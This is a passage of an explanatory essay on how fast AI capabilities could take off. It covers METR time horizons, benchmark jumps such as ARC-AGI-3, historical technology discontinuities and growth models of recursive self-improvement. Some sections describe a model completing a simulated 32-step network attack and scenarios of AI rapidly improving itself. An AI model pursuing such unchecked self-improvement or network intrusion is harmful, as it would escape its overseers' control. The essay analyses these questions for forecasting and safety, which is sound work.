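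METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January table puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates put it at about four months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

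The horizons rise steeply, but there is little sign of any one model leaping far ahead of the rest. METR reports that an exponential curve fits releases from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. The comparison with a hyperbola matters for takeoff because a hyperbola would reach infinity at a definite date.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows it. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically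 valuable work.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 137 minutes on its first set of tasks and 214 minutes on a larger set. If horizons double every seven months, the difference equals about four and a half months of progress. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised some recent values by up to a quarter. An apparent jump equal to a few months of progress could therefore come from the measurement.

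METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. It can still tell that a model has passed 16 hours, but a 20-hour horizon might look much like a 100-hour one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most disputed recent case of a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that it exceeded the trend of earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, said it was close to the trend on Epoch's index.

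One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

The first result is the average number of steps completed, while the second is the share of attempts that completed every step. If every step is equally hard and a failed step ends the attempt, a model that averages 16 steps gets each step right about 95.3% of the time, and a model that finishes 30% of its attempts gets each step right about 96.3% of the time. A gain of one percentage point per step would then account for the difference. If the later steps are harder, as seems likely, Mythos Preview improved by more than that. The estimate is also imprecise, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

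METR's measurement is consistent with both steady growth and a very large jump. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would become roughly 14 to 16 hours by March. Because 16 hours is only a lower bound, the actual horizon could be close to that or far above it.

Claims about Mythos Preview and the ECI need care because the index has two versions, a public one and an internal one kept by Anthropic. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the internal version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes.

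Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview. The closest model in the table is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June alongside Mythos 5. Fable 5 was half a point above the 14-point line, or about two weeks ahead. That supports Marcus's view of general ability, but AISI's finding concerns only cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview could have jumped without much changing an average over dozens of benchmarks.

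### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can rise abruptly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The test consists of game-like environments without instructions, in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

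All of this happened within six months. There was no earlier trend to compare it with, so we can't convert it into years of progress. General ability rose much more evenly over the same three models, from 155 to 162 to about 166 on Epoch's index. A rise of that size could take a model through most of the steep part of one benchmark's curve.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare developers. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by 37 points with no change in the model's size.

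The 30% score in July also matters for Christiano's argument, because a system about half as good as Astra came first, though only six weeks earlier.

### How much larger the models became

It is hard to credit any of these gains to size, mainly because developers no longer publish it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. This appears to be the largest published estimate for any model, about 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. A chart that xAI showed at the launch suggested that reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. If so, Grok 4's pretraining used only about 12 times GPT-4's total compute.

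Grok 4 wasn't above the trend either. It scored 146.9 on Epoch's index, when the trend value was 149. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small, cheap model, had scored 146.4 three months earlier.

Nobody seems to have published compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. If compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, a leading developer would have reached 100 times GPT-4's compute around the end of January 2026. Some of the year's models may therefore have reached that level, but outsiders can't tell which ones, or how much of the compute went into making them larger.

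Indirect evidence about a model's size is weak. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, inferred from a test of factual knowledge that Claude Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Among models whose size is public, accuracy on this test tends to rise with size, but better data could also raise a model's score.

The newest releases add little evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) claims better coding and reasoning, output up to 30% faster than version 5.1, and a lower price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published eight days later, claims better results with fewer output tokens. Faster and cheaper models are unlikely to have many times more active parameters, though better hardware or a smaller profit margin could hide some growth.

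These models are also hard to place on the earlier trend. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model on November 4, according to its *Our latest work*, so differences between scores from before and after that date may come partly from the change in method.

Other tests of the November models again show uneven ability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon, on 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

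The gains since GPT-4 therefore can't be credited to a hundredfold increase in model size or training compute. In the same years, developers changed the training methods, the data, the compute used for each answer and the surrounding software. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same 2026 methods and data and publish all the scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with the methods of its time.

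## How often other technologies have advanced in jumps

Large language models are less than a decade old, so they offer only a short record for judging how often a technology jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks at older technologies, from pyramids to superconductors. It reports clear jumps in 12 of 38 trends, where a jump means more than a century of progress at the previous rate arriving at once.

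### How AI Impacts counted

The researchers began with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came.

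They recorded jumps of at least ten years' progress and called those of at least a hundred years large. They then judged by eye which jumps clearly broke with a well-formed trend, because a noisy record can be a century off its trend even when nothing unusual has happened.

| Trends with at least one | Number out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of ten years or more | 20 | 53% |
| Jump of a hundred years or more | 15 | 39% |
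| Clear jump of a hundred years or more | 12 | 32% |

Just ten events produced all the clear jumps of a century or more. On average, such jumps contributed 14% of a trend's total progress.

### Bombs, bridges and aircraft

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest of these jumps. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. That is one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Reaching that level took about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts used data on individual explosives to calculate a figure of about 7,000 years in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

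The likely reason is that matter typically stores about 100,000 times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per unit of mass, with a wide gap between the two ranges (Grace 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*). Engineers had no natural material that stored an amount of energy in between.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a simpler calculation for bridges. The longest suspension span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, an average of 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at that rate.

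The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in how fast a military payload could cross. But aircraft had been improving steadily. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached around 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Planes couldn't fly the 1,600 miles for another 16 years, so the speed they gained in that time entered the record all at once.

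An AI that improves steadily at research but can't yet finish a project alone could produce the same pattern. But such jumps can sometimes be predicted. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at around 7,000 knots, so Grace thinks anyone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a jump when rockets could cross the ocean.

### What the jumps have in common

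Jumps were much more common in measures that weren't the main point of the activity. The 16 AI Impacts trends for product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, and none had a jump of a century.

This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are competing to improve. The fit is only rough, because there are only six trends and the researchers didn't measure how much effort went into each. Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

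A jump was also often the start of faster growth. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that somebody should check.

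### How much the base rate is worth

The 32% figure is too high for an ordinary technology because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. They also examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the figure downward. Even so, Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed.

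The measured size of a jump can depend as much on the curve fitted to past progress as on the trend chosen. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 400 years of progress. But the size of British warships had grown roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

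It was also a commercial failure, and other record-breakers were less useful than their numbers suggest:

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump | Limit on its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years | A ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 years | Never filled its cargo holds |
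| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 years | Accurate enough only to hit a city |

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. AI Impacts estimates that the first bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 with development included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, and ammonium nitrate cost $5,600 for the same energy. The figures for conventional explosives are too low because they leave out the rest of the bomb, but there was no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. However, cost per ton doesn't capture the importance of one plane being able to carry the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT.

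### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI, the error rate in an image recognition contest and the strength of chess programs, and found no jump in either equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved so steadily that one four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

Yudkowsky's preferred example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he says broke the trend in Go with very little new technology. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. Some experts had thought such a win was a decade away. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) thought the win was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and noted that a forecaster who extended the trend in 2011 had been only one year off.

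Much of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs came from hardware and staff. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more computing power than any earlier Go program was known to have used. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two.

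Hardware doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's strength, though. Brundage reports that its neural networks beat all existing programs even without the search procedure those programs relied on. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly by adding neural networks. AlphaGo therefore looks like a jump of a few years' progress, caused by a sudden increase in spending and a good method that was already spreading.

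AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify as a jump. According to Yudkowsky, it shocked specialists even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them, and unlike the first, it was good enough to start replacing other methods. He credits DeepMind's unusual skill at combining many existing ideas, rather than more computation. The specialists' surprise shows that the result beat their expectations, but those expectations may not have matched the earlier trend. Measuring AlphaFold 2's lead in years would require comparable scores from earlier years, and separating out the effect of spending would require knowing how much computation each system used.

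Two surprises in a row also make the trend ambiguous. Grace counted the first giant pyramid as a clear jump but not the second, because it was no longer obvious what to expect after the first. Similarly, a forecaster in 2020 could have based a prediction for AlphaFold 2 either on the pace set by the first AlphaFold or on the slower progress of the decades before it.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky puts particular weight on the jump in ability that evolution produced in humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Natural selection can't add very many genes in that time, so he infers that the two kinds of brain share nearly all of their design. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet people with those brains can build a nuclear power plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy.

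Evolution can't have selected for ability in each of those subjects separately. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to a brain like a chimpanzee's produced ability in all of them at once. If so, at least one design exists in which a small change yields very general intelligence, and AI developers might come across something similar. Evolution wasn't selecting for such a design, but that doesn't make one less possible.

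*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes and assesses Christiano's answer. Christiano argues that chimpanzees evolved under little pressure to make technology, do science or build on each other's knowledge. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but selection didn't favor those changes. Selection pressures can also change quickly when a species' circumstances change. And selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though the group gains enormously. Abilities that evolution selects for improve smoothly, but other abilities can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve smoothly.

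Yudkowsky agrees that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he objects that Christiano finds a reason to set aside the one known example and then assumes smooth progress by default, without giving a model of intelligence that would produce it.

Language models illustrate Christiano's argument on a small scale. Training optimizes the average loss, which falls smoothly, but it barely targets addition, which can improve abruptly. Christiano accepts that such jumps often happen within a training process, but denies that they happen to the field as a whole, because researchers notice what is useful and work on it.

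Brain size and culture complicate the comparison. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a threefold increase in size would be a modest step between two language models. But humans have achieved more than chimpanzees partly because they have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years; a person raised alone on an island wouldn't invent metallurgy. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two species diverged so recently.

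Culture could turn a gradual improvement into a sudden one. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts on average for

1 / (1 − p) learners

That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small gains in copying accuracy could let a species keep far more of what it learns. Ngo also cites work by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggesting that human brains grew to cope with larger social groups, in which culture is presumably more useful.

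Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals never developed advanced culture. He gives a 40% probability to the idea that culture isn't very useful without better general and social skills, and 15% to the idea that it is too complex to evolve without them. Either would suggest that AI could also improve quickly once it had the prerequisites. He gives the remaining 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but evolution didn't select for it directly, for instance because a first speaker gains nothing without a listener.

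*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans escaped this limit. Language models don't start with this limit because they learn from writing that humans have already accumulated.

Even if evolution missed something simple, developers might miss things too. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If Christiano's argument needs both, and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding, though Ngo doesn't make this calculation and calls his estimates very rough. He finds the argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He notes that AI researchers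 dismissed neural networks for years, and that developers may train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that useful skills follow, as happened with GPT-3.

### From other technologies to AI

AI Impacts intended its count as a starting point, to be revised using evidence about AI itself. Its trends had on average one clear, century-sized jump per 1,000 years of history, which would give a typical trend about a 1% chance of a jump in any decade. That is a reasonable prior expectation, but most of the jumps came after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology may be higher.

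But these jumps are much larger than the ones that matter for takeoff. If training compute grows fivefold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. A developer that suddenly used 100 times the expected compute would be less than three years ahead, and AI Impacts wouldn't record a jump. A low rate of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether one developer could get two years ahead, which might be enough to matter if AI were already speeding up research.

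Ngo also questions whether most technologies are a good comparison for AI, where computing power keeps getting cheaper. He would rather look at fields that depend on a similar resource, such as DNA sequencing. If a new idea works better with more computing power, discovering it later produces a larger jump. AlphaGo shows how this could happen, because hardware alone moved it from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one jump.

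## What a jump would have to do to start rapid self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

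A sudden gain in a language model's abilities would start an explosion of this kind only if several things were true together:

- The gain is in skills that AI research uses.
- It covers enough of those skills that people no longer hold up the work.
- AI research actually goes faster as a result.
- The faster research yields improvements more quickly than further improvements become harder to find.

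Most of the jumps on Wei's list fall at the start, since naming a film from a string of emoji doesn't help anyone build a better model. Programming does help, but removing the human bottleneck takes more than programming. Suppose AI does a share f of the research work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual speed:

speed of research = 1 / (1 − f) times the old speed

If coding is 40% of the work, a model that suddenly became a perfect programmer would speed up research by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 10 if coding is 90% of the work. A jump would therefore speed up research much more if a researcher's skills all depend on one missing component than if they improve separately.

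### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how quickly research improves a technology. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In that case, with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises.

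*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what changes when AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R becomes C × A, where C is the amount of computing. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. A tenfold jump in A has opposite effects in the two cases:

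- if λ − β = 0.1, the growth rate is multiplied by 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26
- if λ − β = −0.1, it is multiplied by 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79

In the favorable case, suppose A at first doubles about once a year. The equation then has A reaching infinity after 14.4 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. An immediate tenfold jump shortens the wait to 11.5 years, because it skips the three years A would have taken to grow tenfold anyway. The jump therefore makes an explosion happen sooner, but only if one was already coming.

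A jump would do more if it changed λ or β. An AI that could coordinate a million copies of itself without duplicated work would have a higher λ, and one that found a new approach to AI might lower β for a while. Yudkowsky's "core of generality" could plausibly do both. The equation treats λ and β as constants, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a jump is to change them.

A also measures efficiency, and a new skill, like GPT-3's addition, doesn't correspond to any particular increase in it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a model built on efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence. The paper treats such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

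### What happens when AI takes over the research

A jump could also complete the self-improvement loop by suddenly making AI able to do research that only people could do before. Suppose a laboratory can then run AI researchers equivalent to 100 times its human staff. If λ is 0.5, research goes √100 = 10 times as fast. Software quality that had been doubling every year would then double every 1.2 months.

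The table follows the growth equation from that point, for a β slightly below λ and a β slightly above it.

| Improvement in A | Time if β = 0.4 | Time if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |
| 1,000 times | 8.6 months | 17 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 13 months | 52 months |

In the right-hand column, progress slows throughout but still produces a thousandfold improvement in less than a year and a half. So over the first year, the size of the initial step matters more than the sign of λ − β, which determines whether growth eventually runs away. The speeds in both columns are optimistic because they assume that software can improve that much and that AI researchers never wait for computing time.

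### Chain reactions and mediocre self-improvers

Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes very good at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops don't behave that way. The reaction in a nuclear pile depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If that number is 0.999, a single neutron leads to a chain of about 1,000 neutrons on average before the chain dies out, but if it is 1.001, the expected number grows without limit.

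The difference eventually becomes enormous, but it may take a while to show. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles after 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if a generation is a month-long cycle of AI research. On this comparison, an abrupt takeoff requires very short cycles or a factor that climbs well above 1.

Human researchers also resemble an outside source that keeps feeding neutrons into the pile. Suppose each improvement enables AI to find k further improvements on average. Each human improvement then leads to 1 / (1 − k) in total, counting itself:

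| k | Improvements per human improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If k rises gradually, progress speeds up tenfold while the loop is still below the threshold, and people in the field would almost certainly notice, which supports Christiano's view. But if one new model raised k from 0.3 to 1.2, there would be almost no such warning. The chain-reaction argument therefore depends on either a large jump in research ability or a rise through the range too fast for anyone to respond.

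Christiano's version requires that AI's contribution add to the human one, so that AI overtakes people at about the time it matches their speed. It also requires that laboratories use mediocre systems when they become available. The idea of such a crossover predates the exchange. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the feedback loop starts in earnest when much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. Bostrom also expected further improvement to become easier during takeoff, the opposite of assuming that ideas get harder to find.

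Yudkowsky accepts that a mediocre self-improver might come before a much better one, but thinks the gap could be a month, or an hour. His evidence is that people went from being mediocre at improving the tools their minds use to barely being able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time by the standards of evolution. This supports the idea that a new process can outrun the one that produced it. It is much weaker evidence that the gap in AI development would be that short, because the comparison gives no way to convert evolutionary time into months of AI development.

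Yudkowsky also described one way rapid self-improvement could start, though he stressed that it was only one possibility. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, applies the AI's successor to itself, gets excited and puts in ten times the computing power. This scenario combines a jump in ability with a jump in spending, and either could happen without the other.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

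In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that tries to put a number of years on takeoff. Its basic formula is simple:

takeoff time ≈ distance / average speed

The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training an AI that can perform only 20% of cognitive tasks to training one that can readily perform nearly all of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He considers 5% too low, because a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

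Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that could automate 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them would take about four orders of magnitude more effective compute, within a range from one to nine. In his median scenario, the effective compute behind the largest models at first grows roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate four orders of magnitude would take four years. But growth speeds up as AI attracts investment and helps with research, so he estimates about three years. He then expects AI far beyond human professionals within another 1 to 12 months.

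A rough calculation shows where the last step comes from:

- today's effort: 20,000 researchers × 2 years = 40,000 researcher-years to double the efficiency of AI software
- after the easy ideas run out: 100 times as much, or 4 million researcher-years
- AI researchers that a tenth of the training compute could run: 100 million
- time for the next doubling: 4 million / 100 million = 0.04 years

The doubling would take about two weeks, though Davidson says about a month. Both figures hold only if 100 million AI researchers, who outnumber the human researchers 5,000 to one, can split the work almost perfectly. If the pace rises only with the square root of the workforce (λ = 0.5), they work about 71 times as fast as the human researchers would, and the doubling takes 2.8 years.

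Davidson's full model includes a penalty for dividing up research, and making that penalty severe can weaken the explosion. So can making it hard to substitute AI for other inputs. In the online version, the explosion disappears under the "conservative" settings, even with those two values put back to normal. So the result is fairly robust to changing one number at a time, but not to setting all of them pessimistically.

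The model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* assumes that capabilities increase continuously with training compute and work on better algorithms, so it can't be used as evidence against jumps. The closest it comes to a jump is a small gap in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) between an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can do nearly all of them. If that gap is one order of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes a year, or less if AI speeds up progress.

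Some of its dates now look wrong. Davidson guessed that investors would start to take AI seriously around 2034, and his median for human-level AI was 2043. His estimate of how long takeoff would last is separate, but it depends on some of the same guesses about spending.

### An explosion in software alone

New chips need factories that take years to build, but a laboratory can install better software the day it is ready. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that AI able to automate AI research fully could cause an explosion through software alone. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the growth equation, r equals λ / β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

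This form lets one estimate r from research done by people. If effort in a field has long been doubling every 24 months and software efficiency every 20 months, r is 24 / 20 = 1.2. The estimate will be wrong if the software also improved for other reasons, such as more computing power for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1, where progress accelerates, so the evidence only slightly favors acceleration over slowdown. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their figures rest heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues. Later papers that reach similar answers are therefore not independent confirmation.

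Davidson and Houlden then account for how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, how far software can improve before it hits its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that software progress would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

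At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, three years of progress is 42 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. But these probabilities come from putting a wide range of guesses into an equation, and nobody has yet observed the process they describe.

### Waiting for experiments and training runs

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that ideas about AI have to be tested, and tests use computing power. A hundred million AI researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time in a queue. Economists represent this with a formula in which a shortage of one input limits the value of the other. With equal weights on research labor L and experiments E:

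research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson's main setting for ρ is −0.5. If labor and experiments both start at 1 and have equal weights, which are invented for this example, multiplying labor alone by 100 multiplies output by only 3.3. Infinite labor would multiply it by four. Any formula with a negative ρ has a similar ceiling, which an explosion in software alone has to overcome.

A jump might still start rapid self-improvement, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If more efficient training let the laboratory run ten times as many experiments on the same chips, output in the example would be 23 times the original instead of 3.3 times. AI researchers could also think harder about which experiments to run, or look for improvements that need very few. This argument is weaker for ideas that work only at large scale. Lourie and colleagues couldn't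 tell from small models which of two designs would be better at larger sizes, and cheaper labor wouldn't have solved that problem. The outcome depends mainly on how much useful research can be done with small experiments.

Training time is a separate constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero quickly enough. This is because a fixed number of trips can multiply A only by a finite amount, however large the gain from each trip.

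The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 = 45 months for the first four doublings

After that, each doubling takes another three months. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but it rises sixteenfold every year.

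Even if training times stay fixed, growth can accelerate if each new system brings a larger gain than the last. For example, three four-month training runs with gains of 2, 4 and 16 times would produce a 128-fold gain in a year. Some improvements also need no new pretraining. AI could adjust an existing model with further training, or rewrite the harness that connects it to its tools, and either takes much less time than starting again. Eth and Davidson consider AI that makes training faster, which would shorten every later cycle, down to some practical limit.

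The length of training runs is a strong argument against an intelligence explosion within days, at least for improvements that need a new model, but a much weaker argument against one that takes a year or two.

### How takeoff can be fast without any jump

None of these models needs an ability to appear suddenly. The formula for the human bottleneck already turns steady progress into an abrupt change. Suppose the share of research work that AI can do rises by ten percentage points every year, starting from half:

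| Year | Share of work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 80% | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 10 times |
| 4.9 | 99% | 100 times |

Research speed rises fivefold in the first four years and tenfold in the next eleven months, even though AI's share rises at a constant rate. In reality, the share would probably rise faster toward the end, because the faster research would go into improving AI. Shortages of computing power would counteract this.

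Christiano could accept this table, because it shows research visibly speeding up for years before the end, as he expects. It is less clear whether it counts as a slow takeoff by his own test, which is about world output. A commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen*, a skeptical post about recursive self-improvement, summarizes Davidson as expecting AI to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. If the lead is long, or if regulation keeps AI out of most industries as Yudkowsky expects, AI companies could go through the whole table before world output had doubled over any four-year period. That would be a fast takeoff with no jump in any ability, and the early sign of it would be faster research inside the companies.

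## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is a better guide to the speedup than the figures AI companies usually publish, which mostly describe how much of the work AI does.

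### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from an index in which Anthropic's own models rate tasks from 0 to 5. At level 3, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, Claude does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, but none had reached level 5, where AI works without any human.

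Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

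Most of Claude's code adds to what people would have written instead of replacing it. Of every eight lines merged now, Claude writes at least 6.4, and at most one of those can replace a line that a person would have written in 2024. Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have given anyone that job, so the fixes didn't save it four years of research time.

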